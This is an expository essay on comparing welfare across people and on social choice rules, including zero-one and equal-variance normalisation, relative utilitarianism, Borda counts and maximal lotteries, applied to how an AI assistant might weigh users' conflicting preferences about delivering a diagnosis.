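Rawls proposed comparing people's shares of primary goods, such as income and opportunities, which are useful whatever a person's aims are. Sen proposed comparing capabilities, meaning what people are actually able to do and be. Both chose these measures rather than satisfaction. Incomes and lifespans are measured in the same units for everyone. These approaches also avoid some strange results of comparing satisfaction. As Pivato notes, a slave who has learned to be content may feel happier than a spoiled millionaire with expensive tastes, but few people would conclude that the slave is better off.

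In the diagnosis example, a developer could count whether each person has the information they need to plan the rest of their life. The frank answer then does best for everyone, including Tom and Wei, who want it least. If the developer also counted peace of mind, the referral might do better for those two, but somebody would have to decide how to weigh information against peace of mind.

Arrow objected to Rawls that combining the many parts of quality of life into one index raises much the same difficulty as comparing satisfaction, because there is no obvious reason to use the same index for people with very different goals. Even health has this problem. *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025) gives the example of a planner who can't say whether someone with poor eyesight is healthier than someone with a stiff neck.

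Sen responded by accepting that some people's lives cannot be ranked against each other. We could say that one person is better off than another only if the first has more of everything on the list. But Pivato shows that the obvious way of building comparisons from several criteria fails. One danger is that the comparisons can conflict with people's own preferences. Suppose the list contains information and calm, each scored from 0 to 10. Priya cares mostly about information and Tom mostly about calm.

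- Priya with information 3 and calm 8 has more of both than Tom with 2 and 7, so she is better off than he is.
- Tom prefers 2 and 7 to information 8 and calm 3, so he is better off with the first.
- Tom with 8 and 3 has more of both than Priya with 7 and 2, so he is better off than she is.
- Priya prefers 7 and 2 to 3 and 8, so she is better off with the first.

Together, these four judgements imply that Priya with 3 and 8 is better off than herself, so we have to either overrule somebody's preferences or stop treating "more of everything" as decisive. Rawls and Sen could accept the first option, since neither wanted welfare to depend entirely on preferences. Overruling preferences is harder to justify for an assistant meant to help people get what they want.

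### A common unit outside people's minds

Caradonna and Raines look for a unit in the world instead of in people's feelings. Their unit is a way of changing outcomes that can be applied in larger or smaller amounts, so that adding 2 units and then 3 has the same effect as adding 5. They define people's utilities as comparable if there is some change of this kind for which t units always add t to everyone's utility:

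u(x after adding t units) = u(x) + t.

In their first example, each person's utility is the number of apples they have plus some function of the amount of bread they have. Utilities of this form are called quasilinear. One more apple adds 1 to anyone's utility, however much they already have. If a loaf adds 5 to Ann's utility and 2 to Ben's, it is worth five apples to her and two to him, and giving it to Ann adds more to the total. Caradonna and Raines prove that, when utilities have a unit like the apple here, Arrow's other conditions together with anonymity and unit comparisons again lead to the utilitarian sum.

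This doesn't show that a loaf makes Ann happier than it makes Ben, since an apple might mean much more to him than to her. Caradonna and Raines say that their utilities needn't match what anyone feels. They ask when a planner can consistently treat people's utilities as measured in the same unit.

With gambles, the unit can be a shift in probability. Everyone in the diagnosis example prefers the earlier lottery, with a 36 percent chance of frank and a 64 percent chance of refer, to the gentle answer, so moving probability from the gentle answer to that lottery can serve as a common unit. On their original scales, a complete move is worth 0.8 to Priya, 0.4 to Tom and 2.4 to Wei. We divide each person's utilities by their own gain to express them in this unit. The second row of the table uses a lottery with a 38 percent chance of frank instead.

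| Chance of frank in the lottery | Gains for Priya, Tom and Wei | Total for frank | Total for refer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 0.8, 0.4, 2.4 | 37.5 | 29.2 |
| 38% | 1.4, 0.2, 2.2 | 21.4 | 54.5 |

The length of anyone's original scale no longer matters. If we multiply Priya's numbers by ten, the gain we divide them by also grows tenfold, so the totals stay the same. But the result now depends on the choice of unit. The first lottery favours frank and the second favours refer, and no fact about the three people determines which lottery to use. The second favours refer mainly because Tom only slightly prefers that lottery to the gentle answer, and dividing by such a small gain makes his other preferences look very large.

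Caradonna and Raines prove that when people maximise expected utility and their preferences are varied enough, there are only two basic kinds of common unit, and all others combine these two. One kind shifts a fixed amount of probability, as in the example, and leads to a weighted sum like Harsanyi's. If everyone agrees about the best and worst outcomes, shifting probability from the worst to the best gives relative utilitarianism, which adds up people's utilities after putting each person's on a scale from 0 to 1. The other kind multiplies the chances of everything except a shared worst outcome by the same factor, and leads to a rule that multiplies people's gains over that outcome. Caradonna and Raines accept that choosing among common units takes further economic or moral reasons.

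Sometimes there is no common unit. If the assistant could only be frank or refer people to a doctor, every shift in probability that Priya liked would be bad for Tom and Wei. The method doesn't help when people's preferences directly conflict like this, and it works in the example only because everyone dislikes the gentle answer enough.

Money can also fail to provide a common unit. In another of Caradonna and Raines's examples, a government can raise the same revenue by taxing either of two goods. Caradonna and Raines first measure each household's welfare by the money it would need, at fixed prices, to live as well as it does now. Adding up these amounts favours taxing the second good, but the amounts have no common unit in their sense. A proportional increase in everything a household consumes does provide a common unit, and it favours taxing the first good.

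*Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) derives a single set of weights from people's preferences over gambles alone, so a developer who accepts the conditions used in the derivation would not have to choose a unit. But other conditions lead to other weights, such as those of relative utilitarianism, so the developer would still have to choose between sets of conditions.

### Knowing the weight only roughly

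None of these methods gives a trustworthy value for w, but they might support a range. If the developer takes the two imaginary observers seriously and allows for some further error, w might lie between 1 and 2.5.

Sen's theory of partial comparability uses such a range to rank options. One option ranks above another if its weighted total is higher for every weight in the range. If its total is higher for some weights and lower for others, the two are unranked. A range with one value gives the ordinary weighted sum, and as the range widens, fewer pairs can be ranked. Each total is linear in w, so we need to check only the two ends of the range.

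| | Total if w = 1 | Total if w = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Frank | 1 | 2.5 |
| Gentle | 1.33 | 1.83 |
| Refer to a doctor | 2 | 2 |

The referral beats the gentle answer at both ends of the range, which rules out the gentle answer. The frank answer beats the referral at one end and loses at the other, so those two stay unranked. The Pareto principle alone could not rank the referral above the gentle answer, because Priya prefers the gentle answer.

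Pivato (2009) argues in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that rough comparisons are enough for many public decisions. If Zara and her family are safe and healthy, while Juan and his are dying of a haemorrhagic fever, we can see who is worse off without a precise scale. Rough comparisons are also enough for decisions such as spending public money on disaster relief or quarantining a few people to protect millions from a plague. The diagnosis example is harder because the stakes on the two sides are much closer.

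Pivato describes two ways to understand the gaps. Either w has a true value that we don't know, or it has no exact value, only a range of acceptable ones. This matters to a developer deciding whether to pay for more research, which might narrow our uncertainty in the first case but couldn't reduce the range to a single value in the second.

"Unranked" does not mean "equally good" in either case. If the frank answer and the referral were equally good, any small improvement to the frank answer would make it better than the referral. But suppose clearer wording makes the frank answer worth 10 percent more to Priya. Its total is now 1.1 × w, which is still below 2 at one end of the range and above 2 at the other. The improved answer is better than the old one but still unranked against the referral.

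### Acting on an incomplete objective

An AI system could handle such an objective by keeping a separate score for each end of the range. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes something similar for an assistant with several utilities. The assistant prefers one option to another only if the first dominates the second, meaning it does at least as well on every score and better on at least one. In the example, the assistant would drop the gentle answer and keep the other two.

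The assistant could then look for evidence that might settle the choice. Evidence that w is at least 1.2 wouldn't help, because the range would still include values on both sides of 2. Evidence that w is at most 1.9 would settle it in favour of the referral. If no such evidence is available, the assistant could hand the decision to its developers or users, or pick one of the two remaining answers at random.

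Another option is to put probabilities on w and use the average, but the result depends on whose scale we hold fixed. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that w is 1 and a 75 percent chance that it is 2.5. If we hold Tom's and Wei's weights at 1, Priya's weight averages 2.125, so the frank answer beats the referral by 2.125 to 2. If we instead hold Priya's weight at 1, Tom's and Wei's weights are 1 each if w is 1, and 0.4 each if w is 2.5. The referral's total is then either 2 or 0.8, which averages 1.1, so it beats the frank answer by 1.1 to 1 even though the probabilities are the same. To average properly, the developer needs a unit that means the same thing in both cases, and the lack of such a unit was the original problem.

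A system with an incomplete objective can also end up with a worse option after making several choices in a row. Suppose the assistant starts with the referral. Its developers offer to switch it to the frank answer, and it may accept, because the two are unranked. Later they offer to switch it from the frank answer to the gentle one. These two are also unranked, since the gentle answer has the higher total when w is below 1.5 and the lower total when w is above 1.5. If the assistant accepts again, it ends up with the gentle answer, which is worse than the referral for every value of w in the range. It can avoid this by remembering the options it has given up and refusing any option that is worse than one of them.

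Current training methods make such objectives hard to learn. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* criticizes the usual practice of making annotators choose between two answers without letting them report that the two can't be compared. A reward model's scores can't represent incomparability either, because any two scores are either equal or one is higher than the other.

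## Putting everyone on the same scale

A developer who can't find out how much more the choice matters to Priya could instead set w by a fairness rule. The rule would set each person's influence over the objective and would need no facts about them except their preferences.

Such a rule should prevent the kind of case that the philosopher Robert Nozick described in 1974, in which a "utility monster" gains far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. If Priya were a utility monster and w were 1,000, an assistant that added up welfare would have to be frank with everyone, even if 900 people felt the same way about frankness as Tom and Wei.

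Relative utilitarianism prevents this by adding up people's utilities after zero-one normalisation, which puts each person's worst option at 0 and their best at 1. In the diagnosis example this makes w equal to 1, so the assistant refers people to a doctor. Priya can add at most 1 to any total, however intense her feelings are.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* distinguishes three reasons for using a rule like this. Someone might believe that everyone's best option is equally good for them, and everyone's worst equally bad. Someone else might accept that people differ but think it unfair for those with more intense preferences to dominate. And someone who thinks there is no fact about how people compare might still want terms that everyone can accept. Only the first reason requires a claim about minds. A developer who relies on fairness has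 to accept that the totals no longer measure welfare. If Priya does have three times as much at stake as Tom and Wei, the developer chooses the referral even though it lowers total welfare.

### Equal ranges or equal variance

Sen objected in 1970 that other scales look just as fair. For example, we could set each person's worst option at 0 and make their utilities for all the options add up to 1. *Statistical normalization methods* recommends a scale that gives everyone's utilities the same variance.

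Variance measures how spread out a set of numbers is. We calculate it by subtracting the average from each number, squaring the results and averaging the squares. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Dividing a person's utilities by the standard deviation of those utilities gives them a variance of 1.

The methods can disagree. Suppose Mara and Joel must choose together from five options.

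| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Joel | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total, zero-one | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total, equal variance | 2.55 | 2.30 | 2.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Total, Sen's alternative | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Zero-one normalisation favours B, and the other two methods favour A. Mara's utilities have a standard deviation of 0.39, and dividing by it turns her 1 into 2.55 and her 0.1 into 0.26. Joel's have a standard deviation of 0.49, so each of his 1s becomes 2.04. Mara's utilities vary less because four of her five options are nearly the same to her. Giving them the same spread as Joel's makes her favourite count for more.

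The argument for equal variance assumes that everyone should have an equal say. Someone who is indifferent between all the options has no say, because adding the same number to every option's total doesn't change the ranking. We could therefore measure a person's say by how far their utilities are from complete indifference. If we treat the utilities as coordinates of a point, the straight-line distance to the nearest point of indifference is proportional to their standard deviation. Giving everyone an equal say then means giving everyone's utilities the same variance.

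But we could measure the distance in other ways. If we look only at the largest difference on any single option, an equal say means equal ranges, which brings back the zero-one method. Adding up the differences instead gives a method based on the average distance from the median. The paper concedes that straight-line distance isn't obviously the right measure. It also argues from voting power that a tiny increase in anyone's weight should improve the expected result by the same amount, as judged by that person. Only equal variance achieves this. If we count only the chance of changing the result, and not how much the change matters, the argument favors a fourth method. Together, the two arguments give equal variance more support than any rival has, but someone who starts from equal influence could still reasonably choose the zero-one method.

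Equal variance also has the practical weakness of depending on how we count the options. If we remove D and E, which neither person wants, the equal-variance totals become 2.22 for A and 2.34 for B, so the winner changes. The zero-one totals stay the same. An AI assistant can phrase one answer in thousands of ways, and a developer would have to decide whether these count as one option or thousands. *Statistical normalization methods* weights each option by a probability fixed before any evidence comes in. The developer would then have to choose those probabilities, since users would disagree about them.

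In the diagnosis example, fortunately, none of this matters. Equal variance puts w at about 0.99, and all three methods favour the referral.

### The axioms behind relative utilitarianism

Several economists have tried to show that there are principled reasons to choose zero-one normalisation over other scales. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) proved that it is the only method that meets a weakened version of Arrow's conditions. Their main change was to drop the part of independence of irrelevant alternatives that makes the combined ranking ignore how strongly people feel.

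Peitler and Schlag reach the same rule with simpler conditions. They require the combined ranking to maximise expected utility, to respect the Pareto principle and to treat people alike. They also split Arrow's independence condition into two parts, using the word "menu" for the options that are actually available:

- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the ranking of the menu doesn't depend on how people feel about options outside it.
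- **Menu independence:** removing an option from the menu doesn't change the ranking of the others.

No rule can meet all five conditions, so Peitler and Schlag weaken one of the last two to apply only to "comparable" options. An option is comparable if each person likes it exactly as much as some lottery over the remaining options, which means that nobody considers it better than all the others or worse than all the others.

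If we weaken menu independence in this way, the only rule left is to rescale each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 over the menu and add them. If we weaken the other condition instead, the only rule left is to do the same over every possible option, whether or not it is available. This second rule is also Dhillon and Mertens's, but they don't cover groups in which some people have identical or exactly opposite preferences, as some users of a popular assistant surely would. Peitler and Schlag's theorems cover these groups. The theorems assume at least 2n + 4 possible options for n people, which is ten for Priya, Tom and Wei.

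The proof is easiest to follow with those three people. It starts with a menu of three artificial options, each the best for one person and the worst for the other two. Swapping Priya's preferences with Tom's has the same effect as swapping the names of their favourite options. A rule that treats people alike must therefore rank those two options equally, and by the same reasoning all three tie. Harsanyi's theorem shows that the rule is a weighted sum. On scales from 0 to 1, each person's favourite scores that person's weight, so the weights must be equal. Adding the frank answer, the gentle answer and the referral to the menu can't change the tie if they all lie within everyone's existing range, so the weights stay equal. Removing the artificial options doesn't change the weights either, because they too lie within everyone's range.

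This proof would be the same if Priya were a utility monster. The rule uses only people's preferences, and a monster's preferences between gambles can be exactly the same as anybody else's. Treating people alike therefore means ignoring any difference in intensity that doesn't affect their preferences between gambles. That is a defensible moral position, but the proof assumes it without giving evidence for it.

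In *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, Karni and Weymark (2024) measure the strength of a preference by the increase in the chance of the person's best outcome, rather than their worst, that would be worth as much to that person. They also add a condition to Harsanyi's. If a change helps one person and hurts another by the same amount on this measure, and nobody else cares, the combined ranking must treat the outcomes with and without the change as equally good. So if a change is worth as much to Priya as a 20-point better chance of the best answer, and sets Tom back by the equivalent of 20 points, it is neither good nor bad overall. Karni and Weymark call this condition a normative judgement. Following Robbins, they treat people as having equal capacities for well-being "even if they do not."

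### Which options set the scale

Under Peitler and Schlag's two theorems, a developer still has to decide whether the scale should cover the available options or all possible ones. Peitler and Schlag borrow an example from the economist David Pearce about five kindergarten children. Under plan X, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of a curable illness. Under plan Y, the fifth child is cured and the others get 1,000 toys each.

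If we set the scale using only X and Y, each of the four children scores 1 for X and 0 for Y. The fifth scores the reverse, so X wins by 4 to 1. If the scale also includes possible plans in which one of the other children dies, losing one toy is a tiny fraction of each child's scale. If losing a toy lowers each of the four children's scores by 0.001, then Y, the plan in which the fifth child lives, scores 4.996 and X scores 4.

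With only two options, scaling to the menu is the same as majority voting, because everyone who isn't indifferent scores 1 for one option and 0 for the other. It can therefore produce cycles, as majority voting does. *Statistical normalization methods* proves that other methods that rescale separately for each decision have the same fault.

The best argument for scaling to the menu is that it sometimes matters which options are available. In an example of Sen's, a polite guest leaves the last apple in the bowl but takes an apple if there are two. This explains why a menu might change what an option means, but not why a child's death should count for no more than a toy.

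A menu scale is also sensitive to extreme proposals. Suppose someone suggests a fourth approach to the diagnosis, in which the assistant sends survival figures nobody asked for. Priya likes this exactly as much as the gentle answer. Tom and Wei hate it. For both of them, the drop from the frank answer to this new option is twice as large as the drop from the referral to the frank answer, so the options that used to span 0 to 1 on their scales now span only 2/3 to 1.

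| | Frank | Gentle | Refer to a doctor | Unrequested figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Tom | 0.67 | 0.87 | 1 | 0 |
| Wei | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.33 |

The frank answer now wins, even though the new option comes last and nobody has changed their mind about the three original answers. Tom and Wei have lost influence over the choice among those three because they strongly dislike the new option. Anyone who controls which options are included could exploit this. A forum post, *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, notes that every normalisation which respects the Pareto principle and doesn't make one person a dictator depends on irrelevant alternatives in some cases, and rewards some people for lying about their preferences.

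Scaling to all possible options removes the menu-setter's power, since the unrequested figures were already among those options. It also lets some decisions matter more than others, so a user who slightly prefers bullet points would no longer count as much as one who is frightened of a prognosis. But the developer would need to know where each answer falls between the best and worst things that could ever happen to each user, which hardly anyone could judge.

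Someone also has to decide which outcomes count as possible. Peitler and Schlag apply the rule to a monopolist that charges students $20 and adults $35 for something that costs nothing to produce. Economists usually measure a buyer's gain as the most the buyer would have paid minus the price. By this measure, students gain $10,000 in total and adults $61,250. If the law required a single price, the firm would charge $30, and students would gain $2,500 and adults $80,000. The single price therefore gives the larger total in dollars. Peitler and Schlag instead divide each group's gain by what it would be at a price of zero, the lowest price they treat as possible. A single price then lowers a student's score from 0.25 to 0.06 and raises an adult's from 0.25 to 0.33. Separate prices are better if the groups are equally large, but the single price is better if fewer than about 29 percent of buyers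 are students. In a market, the cost of production gives the scale a natural end point, but it is much less clear what the end points would be for everything an AI assistant might say or do.

### Hausman's argument

In 1995 the philosopher Daniel Hausman used the zero-one rule to attack the view that a person's welfare consists in the satisfaction of their preferences. His argument has three premises:

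1. The only way to compare how well different people's preferences are satisfied is the zero-one rule.
2. The zero-one rule is unfair.
3. If a theory of welfare doesn't allow ethically acceptable comparisons between people, we should reject it.

It follows that welfare is not preference satisfaction.

Hausman defended the first premise by taking the theory literally. If Priya has the best of everything she can conceive, the world is exactly as she prefers, and the same is true of Tom when he has the best he can conceive. Calling Priya better off than Tom would then require some fact besides their preferences, and under the theory no other fact matters. The same goes for two people at the bottom. Preferences over gambles then fix the positions in between, as long as each person's utilities have a top and a bottom. Hausman's scale covers everything a person has conceived of, not just the options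 in a particular choice.

Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, gives a case that makes the result hard to accept. John and another man both have the life they would choose over every alternative, but John is depressed and the other man is happy. The zero-one rule counts them as equally well off, and would do so even if we could read their minds. Defending the rule by saying that nobody could be depressed in the life he likes best requires a claim about how choices relate to feelings, and the reason for relying on choices was to avoid having to know about feelings.

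Weintraub (1996), in *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, rejects Hausman's arguments for the first premise. *Statistical normalization methods* also denies it, arguing that equal variance compares people using only their preferences. That shows the zero-one rule has rivals, but Hausman could answer that they measure something else. With equal variance, Mara's move from her worst option to her best counts for 2.55 and Joel's for 2.04, although both go from having nothing they want to everything they want. It is hard to see how Mara's preferences could have become more satisfied than Joel's. Equal variance makes more sense as a way to share influence than as a measure of satisfaction.

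Weintraub also argues that the third premise, if true, can undermine other plausible theories of what is good for people. The theory that welfare is happiness might be one example. If a utility monster really is happier than everyone else put together, we can compare their welfare correctly under that theory, but a utilitarian would then have to sacrifice everyone to the monster, which many people would also find unacceptable. One could blame the utilitarian rule of adding up welfare rather than the theory of welfare, but a defender of preference satisfaction could say the same about the zero-one rule.

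Hausman's argument barely affects a developer who uses the rule only to divide influence among people, because that developer doesn't claim that John is as well off as the happy man. But the argument rules out the common shortcut of normalising people's preferences for fairness and then calling the total their combined welfare.

### Expensive tastes and single wishes

Hausman's second premise, that the rule is unfair, depends on what we use the rule for. Suppose Nora needs £20 to have everything she wants and Felix needs £100, and that for both of them satisfaction rises evenly up to that point. If Nora has £10 and Felix has £50, the zero-one rule counts them as equally well off. Someone who wants to help whoever is worst off would then give Felix five times as much as Nora because his tastes are more expensive. From a fund of £20, Felix would get £16.67 and Nora £3.33, which would leave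 each of them two-thirds satisfied.

Relative utilitarianism treats the same people very differently because it compares gains. A pound moves Nora a twentieth of the way up her scale and Felix only a hundredth of the way up his, so Nora gets the whole £20. If there is £100 to share, Nora gets £20 and Felix gets the remaining £80. Expensive tastes therefore hurt a person when money is short but help when there is plenty. These results assume that each person's scale runs to £100 even when the fund is smaller. If the scales covered only the ways to divide £20, each pound would move Felix as far up his scale as it moves Nora up hers, and every division would tie.

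People who care about only one thing do well under the zero-one rule. Suppose an assistant has ten on-off settings. Ida cares only about the first, so getting her way on it is worth 1 to her. Omar cares equally about all ten, so each is worth 0.1 to him. On the first setting, Ida outweighs nine people like Omar who want the opposite. Equal variance reduces her advantage. If we count every combination of settings once, the first setting is worth 2 to her and 0.63 to each of them, so she outweighs three of them but not four. Equal variance had the opposite effect for Mara because only one option in five gave her what she wanted. Half of all combinations satisfy Ida, so her utilities are as spread out as they can be.

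Whether Ida has too much influence is debatable, since she has no say over the other nine settings. *Statistical normalization methods* describes a more worrying case, in which one person's uncertainty between moral theories raises the same mathematical problem. Sophie is 99 percent confident in a form of utilitarianism whose outcomes range from ten billion happy lives to ten billion lives of agony. She gives a 1 percent chance to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. On zero-one scales, the lie is as bad under the absolute theory as ten billion lives of agony are under utilitarianism, so even a 1 percent chance is enough to rule out lying. Similarly, a user who divides the world into the acceptable and the intolerable would have a lot of power over anyone who sees finer differences.

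### People who want others harmed

Normalisation limits how much each person counts, but not what they can want. Suppose a million fanatics want an AI system to torture a man they consider a heretic. On a 0-to-1 scale covering all possible outcomes, torture lowers his score by 0.9, and knowing about it raises each fanatic's score by only 0.001. The fanatics' gains add up to 1,000, so a system that maximises the total should torture him. If the scale covered only two options, torturing him and leaving him alone, each person's gain or loss would be 1, and two fanatics would be enough. The limit that stops a utility monster makes this worse, because it also caps the man's loss at 1, however terrible the torture is.

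A forum post, *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, makes a related objection to a proposal for powerful AI. Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an idea of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the system would do what people would collectively want if they knew more and had thought for longer. In the version the post criticises, delegates representing each person negotiate over what the system does. Negotiation can give hostile people even more influence than a sum does, because they can trade away their threats. In one example, Steve wants everyone else punished. He agrees not to vote for punishment in exchange for something such as extra influence over distant galaxies. The more harm he wants to do, the more the others will give him not to vote for it.

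One commenter replied that the threats depend on utilities without limits. If a person's utilities have a floor, a horrible outcome and an even more horrible one can both be close to it, and the person has little reason to accept the first to avoid the second. Zero-one normalisation sets such a floor. But the reply works only when the two outcomes are close together on the victim's scale, and the post's author expects a very capable AI to find something far worse than whatever the victim would accept. A floor also doesn't address the fanatics' votes in a simple sum.

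To protect people, the same commenter suggested letting them have all knowledge of themselves deleted from others' minds, and ruling out any outcome that includes someone who didn't consent to being there. The author answered that the fanatics believe all heretics deserve punishment, and would still believe it if they had forgotten every individual heretic. The author instead suggests counting a preference about Steve only if it expresses concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of counting it. Harsanyi had also wanted to exclude antisocial preferences such as sadism and envy.

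Such a filter would protect the heretic, but it conflicts with the strong Pareto principle that the theorems in this section assume. Suppose Steve has to move into one of two flats and doesn't care which. A man who hates him prefers the flat he thinks is more humiliating for Steve, and nobody else has a preference. The principle requires the system to choose that flat, whereas under the filter the man's preference counts only if Steve approves. A developer could apply the principle after removing hostile preferences, but would first have to decide which ones are hostile. People who want a violent man locked up may only want to be safe, even though their preference is about him and he would probably not approve of counting it.

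## Whether rankings alone can settle conflicts

Zero-one normalisation uses people's preferences between gambles, but it still treats the distance between the worst and best options as equal for everyone. Voting rules combine people's rankings of the options and don't require anyone to say how much the options matter to them. Many social choice theorists have concluded that some of these rules work without comparing people's welfare.

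### Comparing options two at a time

With only two options, the natural rule is to choose the one more people prefer. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, call this the only reasonable and fair rule for two options, unless we allow chance to play a part. They credit the result to a 1952 paper by Kenneth May.

With more options, we can hold a majority vote on each pair. Tom and Wei outvote Priya every time, so refer beats gentle, refer beats frank, and gentle beats frank. Refer is therefore the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other option. The term is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who studied voting in the 1780s.

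Sometimes there is no such option. In the earlier cycle, every answer loses to one of the others by two votes to one. Cycles are especially common when people are dividing something up. Suppose Priya, Tom and Wei must share £90 and each wants as much as possible:

| | Priya | Tom | Wei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | £60 | £30 | £0 |
| Plan B | £0 | £60 | £30 |
| Plan C | £30 | £0 | £60 |

Tom and Wei prefer B to A, Priya and Wei prefer C to B, and Priya and Tom prefer A to C.

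Duncan Black found a condition in 1948 that prevents cycles. It must be possible to arrange the options in a line so that each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, in either direction. With an odd number of voters, majority voting then always produces a ranking, and the middle voter's favourite comes first. In the original diagnosis example, the answers form such a line from most to least direct. In the cycle over the three answers, Wei prefers both ends of that line to the middle.

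Brandl and colleagues cite a review of 37 studies which found that cycles probably aren't widespread in practice. But cycles become more likely as the number of options grows. In one simulation with 15 voters, the chance of a Condorcet winner fell from 98 percent with three options to 59 percent with 50. An AI assistant usually has far more than 50 possible answers.

### Counting places

The Borda count, named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, always produces a ranking. For each person, it gives an option one point for every option ranked below it, then adds up the points. In the diagnosis example, frank gets 2 points, gentle gets 3 and refer gets 4, so the referral wins again.

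Pairwise majority voting and the Borda count can disagree. Suppose three people rank the possible answers in the order refer, gentle, frank, and two people rank them gentle, frank, refer. Refer beats each of the other answers by three votes to two. But gentle gets 7 Borda points and refer gets 6, because the two people in the minority put refer two places below gentle, while the majority put gentle only one place below refer.

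The Borda count can pick a different winner when options are added, even if nobody changes their mind about the existing ones. Suppose we add two slightly clumsier versions of the gentle answer to the original example, and everyone ranks them just below it. The original gentle answer now overtakes the referral, 9 points to 8, while majority voting still selects the referral. This matters in practice because reward models trained on pairwise choices can end up ranking answers by their Borda counts.

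Voters can also exploit the Borda count by lying about their rankings. Borda reportedly responded that his scheme was for honest people. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three voters rank four candidates, and B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the voter who prefers A moves B from second place to last, B's score falls to 9 and A wins.

### Choosing by lottery

Maximal lotteries use chance to deal with cycles. The margin of one option over another is the share of people who prefer the first minus the share who prefer the second. A lottery is maximal if an option drawn from it has an expected margin of at least zero over an option drawn from any other lottery. A strict Condorcet winner gets probability 1, so the original example again leads to the referral. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) gives an example with 900 voters in which one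 option is certain to win although 300 rank it last.

Now suppose 40 users rank the answers frank, gentle, refer; 35 rank them gentle, refer, frank; and 25 rank them refer, frank, gentle. Frank beats gentle by 30 percentage points, gentle beats refer by 50, and refer beats frank by 20. In a three-way cycle like this, each answer's chance of being chosen is proportional to the margin between the other two.

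| | Frank | Gentle | Refer to a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda points | 105 | 110 | 85 |
| Chance in the maximal lottery | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Chance if a randomly chosen user decides | 40% | 35% | 25% |

The lottery breaks even against each of the three answers. Against the gentle answer, for example, its 50 percent chance of frank gains 0.5 × 30 = 15 points, and its 30 percent chance of refer loses 0.3 × 50 = 15. The gentle answer has the most Borda points but the smallest chance in the lottery.

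Brandl and colleagues prove that, given some background conditions, only maximal lotteries meet two requirements. First, if two separate groups would choose the same lottery, the combined group must choose it too. Second, adding variants of one option must not change the chances of the others, so the clumsier gentle answers would not change the referral's chances. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) extends the theorem from electorates described by shares of voters to groups with a finite number of voters.

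*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes the method for AI alignment, and cites a proof that it follows from the only rule over lotteries that satisfies anonymity, the Pareto principle and independence of irrelevant alternatives. The proof is consistent with Arrow's theorem because it restricts which preferences people can have. According to *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017), such a rule can exist only if each person prefers whichever lottery is more likely to give them the better result. Priya would then choose a 51 percent chance of "frank" and a 49 percent chance of "refer" over the certainty of "gentle", even if she liked "gentle" almost as much as "frank". The proof therefore assumes that people's choices between lotteries don't reflect how strongly they prefer one answer to another.

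Brandl and colleagues think lotteries are most acceptable for frequent, low-stakes choices, such as where coworkers have lunch. The choice of how someone learns about a grave illness is neither frequent nor low-stakes for that person.

### What rankings leave out

Suppose Priya, Tom and Wei keep their original rankings, but the gentle answer is now nearly as good as the best answer for each of them.

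| | Frank | Gentle | Refer to a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Tom | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Wei | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 2.7 | 2 |

The zero-one sum now selects gentle. Majority voting, the Borda count and maximal lotteries still select refer, because the rankings haven't changed. Moving from refer to gentle would lower Tom's and Wei's scores by 0.1 each and raise Priya's by 0.9.

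This result doesn't depend on giving everyone's scale the same length. If Tom and Wei each have a weight of 1, gentle has the highest total whenever Priya's weight is between about 0.22 and 18. So even a very rough comparison between people would settle the choice.

Rankings also leave out facts that involve no comparison between people. With the original utilities, all three people preferred the earlier lottery between the "frank" and "refer" answers over the gentle answer, but with the new utilities all three prefer the gentle answer. A developer who had only their rankings of the three answers couldn't tell these cases apart.

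The previous section's kindergarten example comes from Pearce's *Individual and Social Welfare* (2021). Under plan X, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth child dies. Plan Y saves the fifth child, but the other four get only 1,000 toys each. All three voting rules choose X by four votes to one. Pearce would also choose X knowing only the children's rankings, but would switch to Y after learning what the plans were, even though no child's ranking had changed.

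One could object that this is new information about the plans, not about the children's preferences. Pearce therefore describes a second version, in which four children say X would probably be better and ask to go back to playing, while the fifth would suffer a crisis from which she might never recover. This time the new information is about their preferences, and it still counts against X.

Adding more options might show how much is at stake for each child. Pearce argues that a sympathetic observer who sees only people's rankings would always want this extra information. If her own ranking is coherent whatever people prefer, respects unanimity and treats people alike, Arrow's theorem implies that it must violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, so she has to use people's rankings of other options. The biblical story of King Solomon, which Pearce takes from the economist Piotr Dworczak,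 shows how useful these rankings can be. Two women each claim a baby, and Solomon learns which of them to believe from how they rank a third option, cutting the baby in half.

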